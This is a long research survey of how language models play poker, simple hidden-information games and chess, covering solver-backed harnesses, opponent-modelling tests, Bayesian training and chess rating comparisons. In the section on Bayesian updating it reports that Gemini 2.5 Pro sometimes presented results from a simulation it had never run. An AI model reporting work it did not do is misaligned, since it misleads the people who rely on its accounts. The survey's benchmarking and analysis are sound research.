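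Alternatively, human experts may have supplied knowledge the models lacked. The experts had studied solver output, and their tables for play before the flop give approximate equilibrium frequencies for individual hands. These frequencies are new information to the model unless it had already memorised them. The prompt also forbids the model to override the attack budget with its own judgement. This instruction would be less necessary if the model only had to be reminded of what it knew.

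In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini grade the written reasoning of five LLMs. It scored 20 samples per model from 0 to 2 on whether the reasoning used sound principles, whether it got the facts right, and whether the action followed from it. All five models scored highest on acting on their reasoning. In a small poker game, the strongest model, o4-mini, scored 1.85 on this measure but only 1.56 for factual accuracy. These older models mostly did what their reasoning recommended, but the reasoning was often wrong. That fits missing knowledge or calculation better than a failure to act on knowledge, although the grades don't directly test whether a model picked the right principle.

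For the Claude models, the controls mainly suggest that the improvement came from the experts. For GPT-5.5, the rules and the model both contributed. A more direct test would be to give a model accurate labels for its hand, board and betting line, but no advice, budgets or shortened list. If it then played as well as it does with PokerSkill, the knowledge must already have been in the model.

PokerSkill also raises doubts about how much precise computation this level of play requires. Its budgets are rough numbers that experts set by hand, and it never looks ahead. One passage in its prompt even gives the wrong share of river bets that should be bluffs. It uses bet/(pot + bet), which is half for a pot-sized bet, when the correct share is a third. That formula gives the number of bluffs per strong hand, and the general principles in the same prompt have the right ratio. The experts did rely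 on precise computation that solvers had done long before these games, and they condensed some of what they had learned from it into rules simple enough to fit in a prompt. A model could in principle learn such rules during training.

More calculation might help with the remaining mistakes. Li and colleagues read the hands in which PokerSkill lost most and found badly chosen bet sizes, poor advice for hands on the border between two classes, and a lack of planning across rounds. A player might bet on the flop and turn, then have too little budget left to call a raise on the river. They don't report how often each mistake occurred.

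### Letting a solver decide

Dai and colleagues' ToolPoker connects Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to a poker solver. At each decision, the model writes a query describing the cards, the bets and the legal actions. The software returns the solver's recommended action, along with each side's chance of winning and likely range of hands. The model then explains the decision and gives its action.

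The model first learned from 5,000 worked examples that included such queries. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for matching the solver's action and −1 for any other action. It also received rewards for using the right format and making successful queries.

The researchers tested ToolPoker mainly on two simpler forms of poker. Leduc hold'em has a six-card deck, one private card per player and one shared card. Limit Texas hold'em uses the full deck. Both fix the size of each bet, while no-limit poker lets players choose it and so has many more possible situations. The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games. CFR+ and Deep CFR are versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, and the averages also include three RL programs.

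| Player | Leduc: against CFR+ | Leduc: average | Limit: against Deep CFR | Limit: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | −68.5 | −73.0 | −101.0 | −121.6 |
| Same model, trained to play without a solver | −34.0 | −40.5 | −70.2 | −77.6 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | +6.8 | −5.0 | +45.0 |

A single game of limit hold'em can be worth up to 99 chips, so a 5-chip loss over 100 games could easily be luck. The improvement over the original model is more convincing because ToolPoker did better against every opponent in both games. A three-player version also beat GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen model.

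The solver handles nearly all of the strategy, and the model only has to describe the position correctly, query the solver and play the action it recommends. Access to the solver was not enough by itself. Without the reward for matching the solver's action, the model lost 54.5 chips to CFR+ in Leduc, not much better than its result with prompting.

Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to queries that misdescribe the position and to replies that don't follow the solver's answer. A training example in their paper has similar faults. It lists each player's contribution to the pot as 10 chips, but the query lists it as 6. The final answer is to call, although there is no bet to call and the query doesn't include calling as a legal action. If many examples were like this, the model may have learned some of its mistakes from them.

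An ordinary program could pass the position straight to the solver and avoid both kinds of error. ToolPoker's advantage is that it can explain its decisions in words. Its results show that a small LLM can learn to use a solver, but they are not evidence that it can estimate an opponent's range or work out a balanced strategy.

### Training on poker decisions

Dai and colleagues trained one version to play without a solver. It first imitated 5,000 explained decisions, then learned from rewards based on a solver's regret values. Its loss to CFR+ over 100 games fell from 36 chips to 2 in Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and by half in Leduc. The model's explanations began to sound professional but were often wrong. In one, it described calling as the only correct action when calling was illegal.

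Dai and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation of LLMs. A 7-billion-parameter model that began with only 5,000 examples is weak evidence for such a general claim, and others have trained on much more data.

An early attempt, *PokerGPT* (2024), fine-tuned an LLM on records of real games. In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) point out that the records often omitted the players' private cards and came from low-stakes tables. The model was therefore learning from weak players.

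In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used solver decisions instead, training Llama-3-8B on 110,000 and testing it on 11,000 others. The model matched the solver's exact action and bet size 26% of the time before this training and 78% afterwards, compared with 54% for GPT-4. The architecture stayed the same, so the gain supports the view that LLMs play poorly because they lack training.

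But the trained model then lost to GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The match lasted only 1,000 hands, too few to measure the size of the loss reliably, but two patterns in the play may explain why imitation was not enough. First, GPT-4 often bet into an opponent who had raised before the flop, which solvers rarely do. It made this bet in 15 hands and won all 15. The training data was based on good play from both sides, so it had few examples of how to respond. Second, the trained model was too passive, betting or raising less than half as often as GPT-4 after the flop.

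The training data may have contributed. Zhuang and colleagues built it around six-player poker but played the match with two players, who should play a much larger share of their hands. They also favoured situations where the solver chose one action more than half the time, which gives a model little practice at mixing its actions.

Maugin and Cazenave built SpinGPT, which specialises in short three-player tournaments, from another Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 320,000 decisions Maugin had made as a professional player, then trained it to prefer a solver's choices, using 270,000 solver-generated hands and some of the original data. The two stages took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. The final model matched the solver's action 78% of the time, if bet sizes that differ by up to half a big blind count as matches.

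The best-known result comes from the version trained only on Maugin's play. It beat Slumbot by 13.4 ± 12.9 bb/100 (95% confidence interval) over 30,000 hands, so the true margin could be close to zero. Tournament players start with 25 big blinds, and going all-in is often correct with so few. Slumbot plays with 200, and the model at first lost heavily by going all-in far too often. The winning version included code that Maugin and Cazenave added to replace each all-in with a smaller bet or raise.

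The solver training seems to have helped, since the final model beat the earlier version by 13.2 ± 7.2 bb/100 in a match with 25 big blinds each. But the researchers didn't test the final model against Slumbot, or either version against GTO Wizard AI, so it isn't clear whether this training would improve a model more than PokerSkill's rules would.

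## Controlled tests of opponent modelling and probability estimates

A poker player can lose by misjudging the opponent's cards or by acting badly on a sound judgement, and a win rate doesn't show which happened. Researchers can separate the two errors by choosing an opponent whose rules or hidden cards they know. They can then calculate the correct probability at each decision and compare it with the model's estimate.

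The usual measure is squared error:

(stated probability − correct probability)²

If the opponent is a program that chooses left with probability 0.7, a model that forecasts 0.4 has a squared error of (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Guessing 0.5 with no information about the opponent would give a smaller error, 0.04. Scoring forecasts against the true probability also removes luck, whereas even a perfect forecast of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21 when scored against the opponent's actual choices.

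### Better play from poor forecasts

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested LLMs on a simple form of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. The main opponents are three learning programs. The simplest tracks how often the LLM chooses each place. The second models the LLM as that kind of learner and tries to outguess it, and the most sophisticated models both kinds.

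A player can do well in this game with inaccurate probabilities, because the best choice depends only on whether the probability is above or below 50%. If the opponent will go left 55% of the time, a seeker who estimates 95% makes the same choice as one who estimates 55%, even though the 95% estimate has a squared error of 0.16.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved after learning the right moves from recorded games. Against the most sophisticated program, it won 52% of rounds as seeker and 49% as hider, up from about 36% in both roles. A version that also learned to write out a prediction before moving improved too. But its forecasts on six recorded matches had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Xie and colleagues inferred these forecasts from the model's confidence in its next token, so some of the error may be overconfidence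 that wouldn't appear if the model stated a number.

### Training on probabilities

The researchers then trained the same model to forecast directly, using 240 recorded ten-round matches. The prompt included the moves so far and a description of the opponent's type and settings. One version learned to output only the probability of the opponent's next move. On 60 new matches, its mean squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.081 before training and 0.059 for always answering 0.5. Its typical error fell from about 28 percentage points to 10.

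Another version also had to output the opponent's internal state, a list of 2 to 37 numbers from which the program calculates its next move. This version's error was 0.098, worse than the untrained model's. This is surprising, because anyone who knows the state and the rules can calculate the probability exactly.

The comparison was uneven, though. The second version had much more to write, and it had to update its own list from the previous round, so mistakes could carry forward. It performed best after 50 training updates, and the other version after 500. About 3% of its answers were missing or invalid, and each counted as an error of 1, while its error on valid answers was 0.070. Xie and colleagues trained each version from a single random seed, against opponents whose settings never changed, and they say the experiment can't establish that LLMs are unable to learn hidden states.

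Training on probabilities alone improved the model's forecasts eightfold without changing its architecture or the information in its prompt, which suggests that the forecasts had been poor because of a lack of training. But the improvement depended heavily on the description of the opponent. In another set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. After more training with the description missing from half the examples, the error without it fell to 0.034, about a third lower than after the same amount of training with the description always present. The forecasts got better against the two more sophisticated opponents and worse against the simplest.

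### Applying known rules and inferring unknown ones

Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and no extra training. When the prompt contained the exact rules of the opponent's program and the model could carry its calculations forward from round to round, it gave the correct probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic.

When GPT-5.4 was not given the rules or the opponent's type, its error was about 0.06, a typical miss of 24 percentage points. A predictor trained on other matches against these opponents had an error of 0.019 from the same observations. The matches therefore contained useful evidence, at least for a player who knew what sorts of opponent to expect. GPT-5.4 was also worse than a constant answer of 0.5 at estimating what the opponent expected it to do. When the researchers supplied that expectation, it made the best choice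 in 96% of decisions, up from 67% when it relied on its own estimate. This comparison covers only six matches, but the difference is large.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* supports the same distinction between applying a known model and working one out. For one task, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight classes of protein and told the LLM how likely each experimental result was for each class. The LLM had to update its probabilities as results came in. Without written reasoning, all five open models they tested did this badly. With reasoning, three newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

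In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so a program has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run a simulation, and sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never run. Once it could write and run Python (level 3 help), its estimates were nearly exact. For this kind of calculation, the 2025 model was limited when it worked "from prompts alone", in the PokéAgent organisers' phrase, and a code tool removed that limit.

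Neither poker nor Pokémon comes with such a list of probabilities. To learn something from a bet, a player has to estimate how often this opponent would make it with each hand. Foul Play gets much of the equivalent information about Pokémon teams from usage statistics, while an LLM playing from a prompt has to supply its own estimates.

Filbry and colleagues asked LLMs for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers could all be true together. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every model and type of check. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the share of inconsistent sets fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A harness that starts a new conversation for every move may therefore get inconsistent estimates even from a model that can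 give consistent ones within a single conversation.

### Which decisions go wrong

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored about 1.2 million decisions by three open, non-reasoning models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. At each decision, they asked the model for its move and then, in a separate request, for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding. They compared the moves with an equilibrium strategy and the beliefs with those that follow from that strategy.

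Their results don't establish which kinds of decision lose the most value. Most of their scores measure how far a model's play is from one particular equilibrium, and a move can be far from that equilibrium without losing any value. The score that comes closest to measuring lost value is the share of moves worth within 0.01 payoff units of the best available.

| Game | Main source of uncertainty | Options per decision | Near-best moves |
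|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Opponent's card | 2–3 | 87% |
| Kuhn poker | Opponent's card | 2 | 80% |
| Dark Hex | Opponent's stones on the board | 1–4 | 65% |
| Liar's Dice | Opponent's die | 1–12 | 56% |
| Goofspiel | Opponent's simultaneous bid | 2–4 | 51% |

The models most often missed a near-best move in Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes, and in Liar's Dice, where they raise or challenge claims about the dice. They could still have lost less value overall in either game than in poker, because the share of near-best moves doesn't reflect the size of each mistake. That share also depends on the number of options, since a player choosing at random will find a good move more often when there are only two. The low average in Goofspiel comes largely from OLMo, which chose a near-best move 21% of the time, compared with about 65% for the other two models.

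The models' stated beliefs were inaccurate. Kingston and colleagues measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to reach the correct answer. For example, if the correct chances of two cards are 80% and 20% and the model gives 50% to each, the error is 0.30. The three models averaged 0.25 to 0.29. A player who kept its starting belief throughout each hand would have averaged about 0.17, because at many decisions there is nothing to update on yet. After a player's first decision in a hand, the models' average error was 0.42 to 0.43, about the same as if they had ignored the opponent's actions.

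Avoiding some of these errors takes no difficult calculation. Leduc has two cards of each rank, so a player who holds a king and sees another on the table knows that the opponent can't have a king. The prompt included this rule, but the models still sometimes gave the impossible card a positive probability, possibly because the example of the answer format had three non-zero numbers.

The models' moves also did not follow closely from their stated beliefs. Where Qwen's and Mistral's moves varied with the situation, they were the best response to the stated belief 17 to 19 percentage points more often than random moves would be. OLMo's did slightly worse than chance. The wording of the two requests may have contributed to this mismatch, because only the question about beliefs described an unexploitable opponent.

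Other failures came from the test settings. In Kuhn poker, OLMo ignored its own card when the software always took its most likely reply, but its choices began to depend on the card when the software allowed a little randomness. An earlier prompt had also mostly avoided the problem. It is unclear how much of this applies to the LLMs that play poker at GTO Wizard's level of difficulty, because larger models that reason before answering were not tested.

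### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Training can improve belief updating. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) asked LLMs to recommend one of three flights to a simulated customer in each of five rounds. After each recommendation, the customer revealed their own choice. The LLM had to infer from these choices how much the customer cared about price, duration, stops and departure time.

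A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the LLMs barely improved between the first and last rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models, one on the customer's true choices and the other on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. Neither version had trained on hotels or shopping. The table gives final-round accuracy.

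| Model and task | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B, web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on customers' true choices, probably because the guesses depend only on what the assistant could know at that point. In the first round, a customer's true choice may reflect preferences that the assistant could not yet have guessed, so a model that learns to predict it is partly learning noise.

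The skill transferred to hotels, where the task has the same structure, and to shopping, where products have long descriptions and the customer's goals are harder to list. This is good evidence that the original failures came from training. But these customers had fixed preferences and no reason to hide them, and the study did not test the trained models against opponents who do have a reason, such as poker players.

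Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal layers of two trained versions of Gemma. The version taught by the Bayesian program matched the program's choices 84% of the time, and the version trained on true choices did so 69% of the time. Simple classifiers could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both, more accurately from the first. Copying the first version's estimates into the second improved the second's choices, though not to the first's level. Bayesian training seems to have improved both the model's estimates and its use of them.

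Wrong beliefs can come from a wrong starting estimate as well as from poor updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that LLMs predicting biased coins often start from the wrong probability but then update broadly as Bayes' rule requires. In that case, enough examples in the prompt can correct the estimate without training.

### Choosing at random on purpose

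An equilibrium strategy often requires a player to choose the right frequency for each action and then follow those frequencies. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested these two steps separately in six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

For the first step, Foster used a game with these prizes, where the first number in each cell goes to Row and the second to Column:

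| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time, even though Top offers the prize of 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal at p = 1/2, whatever Row's own prizes are. Column plays Left with probability 1/8, which makes Top and Bottom each worth an average of 1.875 to Row. If Row always plays Top, an opponent who notices will always play Right, and Row will get only 1.

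With reasoning on, the six models played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment, so this mistake isn't unique to LLMs. Players make it when they respond to their own prizes and neglect how the opponent will react.

When Foster replaced the 8 with a 2, which removes any reason to favour Top, the models nearly always chose whichever move the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had varied the order, each move was chosen 50% of the time on average, which made the models appear to mix the two evenly.

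In the second step, Foster removed the opponent and told the models to choose an option with a given probability, from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably, even when they could see their earlier choices. Access to a random-number generator greatly improved their accuracy. In the game, though, most models remained exploitable even with the generator, because a generator doesn't help a player who has chosen the wrong frequencies.

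LLMs can't randomise, even though software normally picks their tokens at random, because the final token is usually almost certain once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. Nothing makes the variation in its reasoning match the requested 25%. *Failure to Mix* (2025), which found the same weakness in earlier models, attributes it to training that discourages probabilistic output. The simplest remedy is to give the model a random number generator. However, a generator alone is unlikely to fix the unbalanced ranges that GPT-5.3 had in poker if the model never considered how often to re-raise with each hand.

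*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that stronger models played more randomly after being told that uniform random play was the equilibrium, while weaker models stayed predictable regardless of the prompt.

### Adding an opponent model to the harness

If LLMs can use a correct belief but struggle to form one, software could form it for them. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that provides level 2 help along these lines in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. The harness gives the LLM an equilibrium strategy from a solver, probabilities for the opponent's playing style, and suggestions about what it may have overlooked in similar past situations. The LLM then chooses the move.

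The software calculates the style probabilities by comparing the opponent's moves with profiles such as "aggressive" or "conservative". It combines all completed games with the most recent ten:

belief = 0.85 × (belief from all games) + 0.15 × (belief from the last ten)

If the whole record gives a 60% chance that the opponent is conservative and the last ten games give 90%, the LLM receives a combined estimate of 64.5%. A separately calculated estimate like this also varies less than the LLM's own. Chen and colleagues found that an LLM's probability estimates for an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in the same situation.

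SAGE played 360 games against six styles of opponent, then played again with one part removed at a time. The table gives average winnings per game.

| Player | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Solver's strategy alone | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |
| SAGE without the solver's strategy | 0.83 | 0.27 | 2.42 |
| SAGE without the opponent model | 1.01 | 0.43 | 1.78 |
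| SAGE without past-game suggestions | 1.11 | 0.42 | 2.47 |

The opponent model mattered most in Goofspiel, where each round reveals both bids, so habits are easy to spot. In the other two games, the solver's strategy mattered more. Several of the smaller differences could be luck. Removing the past-game suggestions in Leduc lowered the total by 12 chips over 360 games, about one large pot. In Liar's Dice, where each game is worth one point, the effect of the opponent model was smaller than the standard error of the difference.

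These opponents also suited SAGE, because its software already had profiles of the styles it would face. Its results were mixed against other game-playing agents, which didn't have to fit any profile. In Leduc, it won only five of 60 games against an LLM given only the solver's strategy, and lost almost three chips per game. An opponent close to equilibrium offers little to exploit, so acting on a mistaken profile can easily lose more than it gains.

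SAGE did better against the six styles than the solver's strategy alone, so some part of the combination turned beliefs about the opponent into profitable deviations from that strategy. That part could be the LLM's judgement, as it was when GPT-5.4 improved after receiving the correct belief. But Chen and colleagues did not compare SAGE with a program that calculated the best response from the same style probabilities. If such a program won as much as SAGE, the LLM's judgement would be unnecessary.

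## Chess and other board games with nothing hidden

In chess, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, so playing well comes down to keeping track of the pieces and looking ahead. Language models should therefore do much better at chess than at poker and Pokémon if they lose those games mainly because of chance and hidden information. If they lose because they can't carry out long exact calculations, they should struggle at least as much at chess.

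### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines an evaluator, which scores positions, with a search, which selects the positions to score. The usual unit is the centipawn, one hundredth of the value of a pawn (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*). Deep Blue, the first engine to defeat a world champion, used a scoring formula written by people. Stockfish once did the same but now uses a neural network.

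The search assumes that each side will pick its best move. Suppose White is considering moves A and B. After A, Black has two replies, which the evaluator scores at +30 and +90 centipawns for White. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +30. After B, the first reply the engine examines scores −50. B is therefore worth at most −50, which is worse than A, so the engine skips Black's other replies to B.

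This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, can greatly reduce the number of positions the engine scores without changing the result. If every position offers 30 moves, looking two moves ahead for each side means scoring 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. Alpha-beta needs to score only 1,799 if it examines the best moves first. The engine can use the time saved to look further ahead.

### The verdicts of 2025

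Language models played poorly in early chess tests. *LLM CHESS* (2025) evaluated more than 50 models and found that only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that picks its moves at random.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *ChessArena*. They tested 13 models in more than 800 games, along with exercises in basic understanding, choosing moves and solving puzzles. No model beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates amateur players, and some lost to random play.

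*ChessArena* appeared at a conference in July 2026, but Liu and colleagues released a first version in September 2025, and the results are for models of that time. The best models have since improved so much that neither conclusion applies to them.

### Game Arena's chess ratings

Chess was the first game on Game Arena, which opened in 2025. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print the prompt template, which gives the position in FEN, a standard one-line notation, along with the moves so far and the model's colour. It includes an instruction to reason step by step and a warning that the move must be legal, but no list of legal moves. It includes the moves so far because some early models struggled to read FEN and could follow a game only from its moves. The prompt provides level 0 help, or at most level 1.

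The platform calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A draw counts as half a win and half a loss. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all the results, converts each strength γ to a rating of 400·log₁₀γ, and shifts the ratings so that the weakest model is at 0. A model rated 400 points above its opponent has ten times the strength and an expected score of 10/11, or 91%.

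Each pair of models can play up to 40 games, 20 with each assignment of colours. To save money, the scheduler cuts that number once it is confident which model is stronger. If its confidence q exceeds 95%, it keeps only this share of the target:

1 − [20(q − 0.95)]³

At 98% confidence, the share is 78%, so the target falls from 20 games to 15 per colour assignment. Plomecka and colleagues checked the rule on an earlier tournament, in which 18 models played all 6,120 possible games between December 2025 and May 2026. The scheduler would have needed 1,462 of those games and put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament.

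In February 2026, Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. The table shows 12 of the 39 models that the platform had rated by 11 November 2026.

| Model | Chess rating | 95% interval | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1608 to 1687 | 16,255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 1422 to 1496 | 11,455 |
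| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1400 to 1467 | 6,684 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | 1334 to 1406 | 2,993 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 1276 to 1347 | 9,176 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1275 to 1352 | 2,231 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1215 | 1172 to 1251 | 8,727 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 1087 to 1173 | 6,128 |
| o3 | 931 | 880 to 970 | 19,572 |
| Grok 4.7 | 844 | 792 to 882 | 29,989 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 763 | 715 to 801 | 3,071 |
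| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | −111 to 78 | 7,244 |

These ratings imply that Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 92% against Gemini 3 Flash, one of the leaders in February, and that Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 96% against its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Gains this large between neighbouring versions make it unlikely that the models have already reached a fixed limit.

The amount a model writes doesn't explain its ranking. Grok 4.7 writes 13 times as much per move as Claude Fable 5.2 but rates 471 points lower. The models also search far fewer positions than an engine. If a model could describe and judge a position in ten tokens, Gemini 4 Carbon's 16,000 tokens per move would cover about 1,600 positions, a tiny fraction of what Stockfish examines in a second. That fits Kelly's view that the models rely on judgement to narrow the options.

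Much of that judgement seems to be specific to chess. Plomecka and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a nearly equal overall rating at the time. Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, and lost 13. It lost all eight of their chess games. Opus 5 also wrote roughly two to three times as much as its opponent in the other four games and only slightly more in chess, so effort may explain part of the reversal. But if a general ability to look ahead decided all five games, Opus 5 should have won or drawn at least one game of chess, given how often it won the others.

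The harness, meaning the software around a model, affects ratings here too. Eight models played again after their harness was upgraded, and their ratings across all ten of the platform's games rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of models that kept their old setup changed by −27 to +19 points. Several of the upgraded models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are still at the bottom in chess.

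### The engines' lead

Game Arena's pool contains no engine, so its ratings don't measure how far the models are from specialist play. Bhaskar and colleagues made that comparison with slightly older models. Each model played 32 games at high reasoning settings against eight engines of different strengths, and the researchers converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, a free chess website.

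| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median FIDE Master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned by self-play, following AlphaZero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) takes its figure of 2987 from the same paper, and that rating is for Leela's neural network alone, without search. At that rating, the network would score about 99% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leela with search, or Stockfish, would lead by even more. Each model played only 32 games, so its rating could be off by more than 100 points, but that is small compared with a gap of almost 800.

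Three models appear in both tables or in the full Game Arena list, which allows a rough estimate of a Lichess rating for the newest leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. It rates 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro in Game Arena. But rating gaps are larger there than on the Lichess scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.6 Luna by 614 points in Game Arena and by 379 on the Lichess scale. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead would therefore be about 200 to 330 Lichess points, which gives it a rating of roughly 2400 to 2530. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the best prompted model plays about as well as a FIDE Master, a title two steps below grandmaster. It would still be at least 450 points behind a network that plays without search.

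### Puzzles with one right move

A language model could play strong chess from memory, since the internet is full of recorded games and analysis. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) makes this less likely by using 100 positions that appear nowhere else. Epoch's program plays the first six moves for each side at random, then has Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searches for positions where only one move was best and the weakened version missed it. The program discards puzzles with obvious answers, such as capturing an undefended piece.

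When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the highest score by a model was below 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved 40% to 50%. Models score on average 5.4 percentage points lower on the humans' sample than on the full set, so the sample was somewhat harder.

An audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. Epoch has since changed the harness to prompt a model to continue and, if the budget runs out, to answer at once. Scores from before and after the change are broadly similar but not strictly comparable.

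Bhaskar and colleagues used a more lenient standard on 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, counting a move as a mistake only if it reduced the expected win rate by at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake on the first move in 82.5% of puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 81.9%. They also asked for the whole line of play, with the best moves for both sides. Gemini gave a line without mistakes in 66.9% of puzzles, so it went wrong later in about a fifth of the puzzles it had started well.

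In ordinary positions from human games, Gemini's first move was sound 89.0% of the time and its whole line 63.0%. Errors accumulate over long calculations, as the architectural explanation predicts. But this happens to people too, and these figures don't show whether errors accumulate faster for a language model than for a person.

### Illegal moves and bad ones

A model can lose by making illegal moves or by choosing poor legal ones. An illegal move may mean that the model has lost track of the board, or only that it wrote the move in the wrong format.

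*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts a move as illegal if it breaks the rules in that position or if the software can't read it. Combining the two in a single count can be misleading. Unreadable moves made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers but only 0.07% of those from GPT-4o and from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, and this difference reflects how the models write moves more than how well they play chess.

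Supplying legal moves removes most of this problem. In *LLM CHESS*, a model can ask for a list of them before it chooses, yet most models still couldn't reliably beat random play. The list offers a model the same legal moves that the random player chooses from, so not knowing the rules can't explain this result. Those models chose bad moves or failed to follow the conversation format, which the benchmark also tests. Measuring the list's effect would require running the same model with and without it and keeping everything else fixed. *LLM CHESS* reports that scores varied widely with the prompt format, so a small change like this could matter.

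Low-cost models show the same weakness in a newly designed strategy game. According to *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), small language models did no better than random play. The best of the paid models won 40% of its games against a simple rule-based player. A search that ran for 60 milliseconds won 95% against the same player, though the search and the models never played each other.

### Transformers that play without search

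In *Amortized planning with large-scale transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the Transformer architecture can do the computation that chess requires, since no amount of training would help if it couldn't. They trained a Transformer on an engine's evaluations until it could choose strong moves without searching. "Amortized" means that the look-ahead is done during training, so choosing a move during play takes only a quick pass through the network. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the result as near-superhuman.

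The Leela network rated 2987 is also a Transformer. It has 240 million parameters, which is tiny by LLM standards, and treats the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. Earlier research found that its internal layers represent the pieces, the legal moves and some of the possible tactical sequences. It may therefore do a form of look-ahead inside a single pass.

These networks show that Transformers can be trained to play strong chess. They go directly from a board position to move probabilities and winning chances without generating text, so they aren't language models. Their results don't establish whether a model that has to read, reason and answer in text can play as well.

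### Teaching language models to look ahead

*Mastering board games by external and internal planning with language models* (Schultz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to combine a language model with search. In external search, separate software keeps the tree of possible moves and uses the trained model to suggest and evaluate them, much as AlphaZero's search uses its network. In internal search, the model learns to write out the tree as text and then choose a move.

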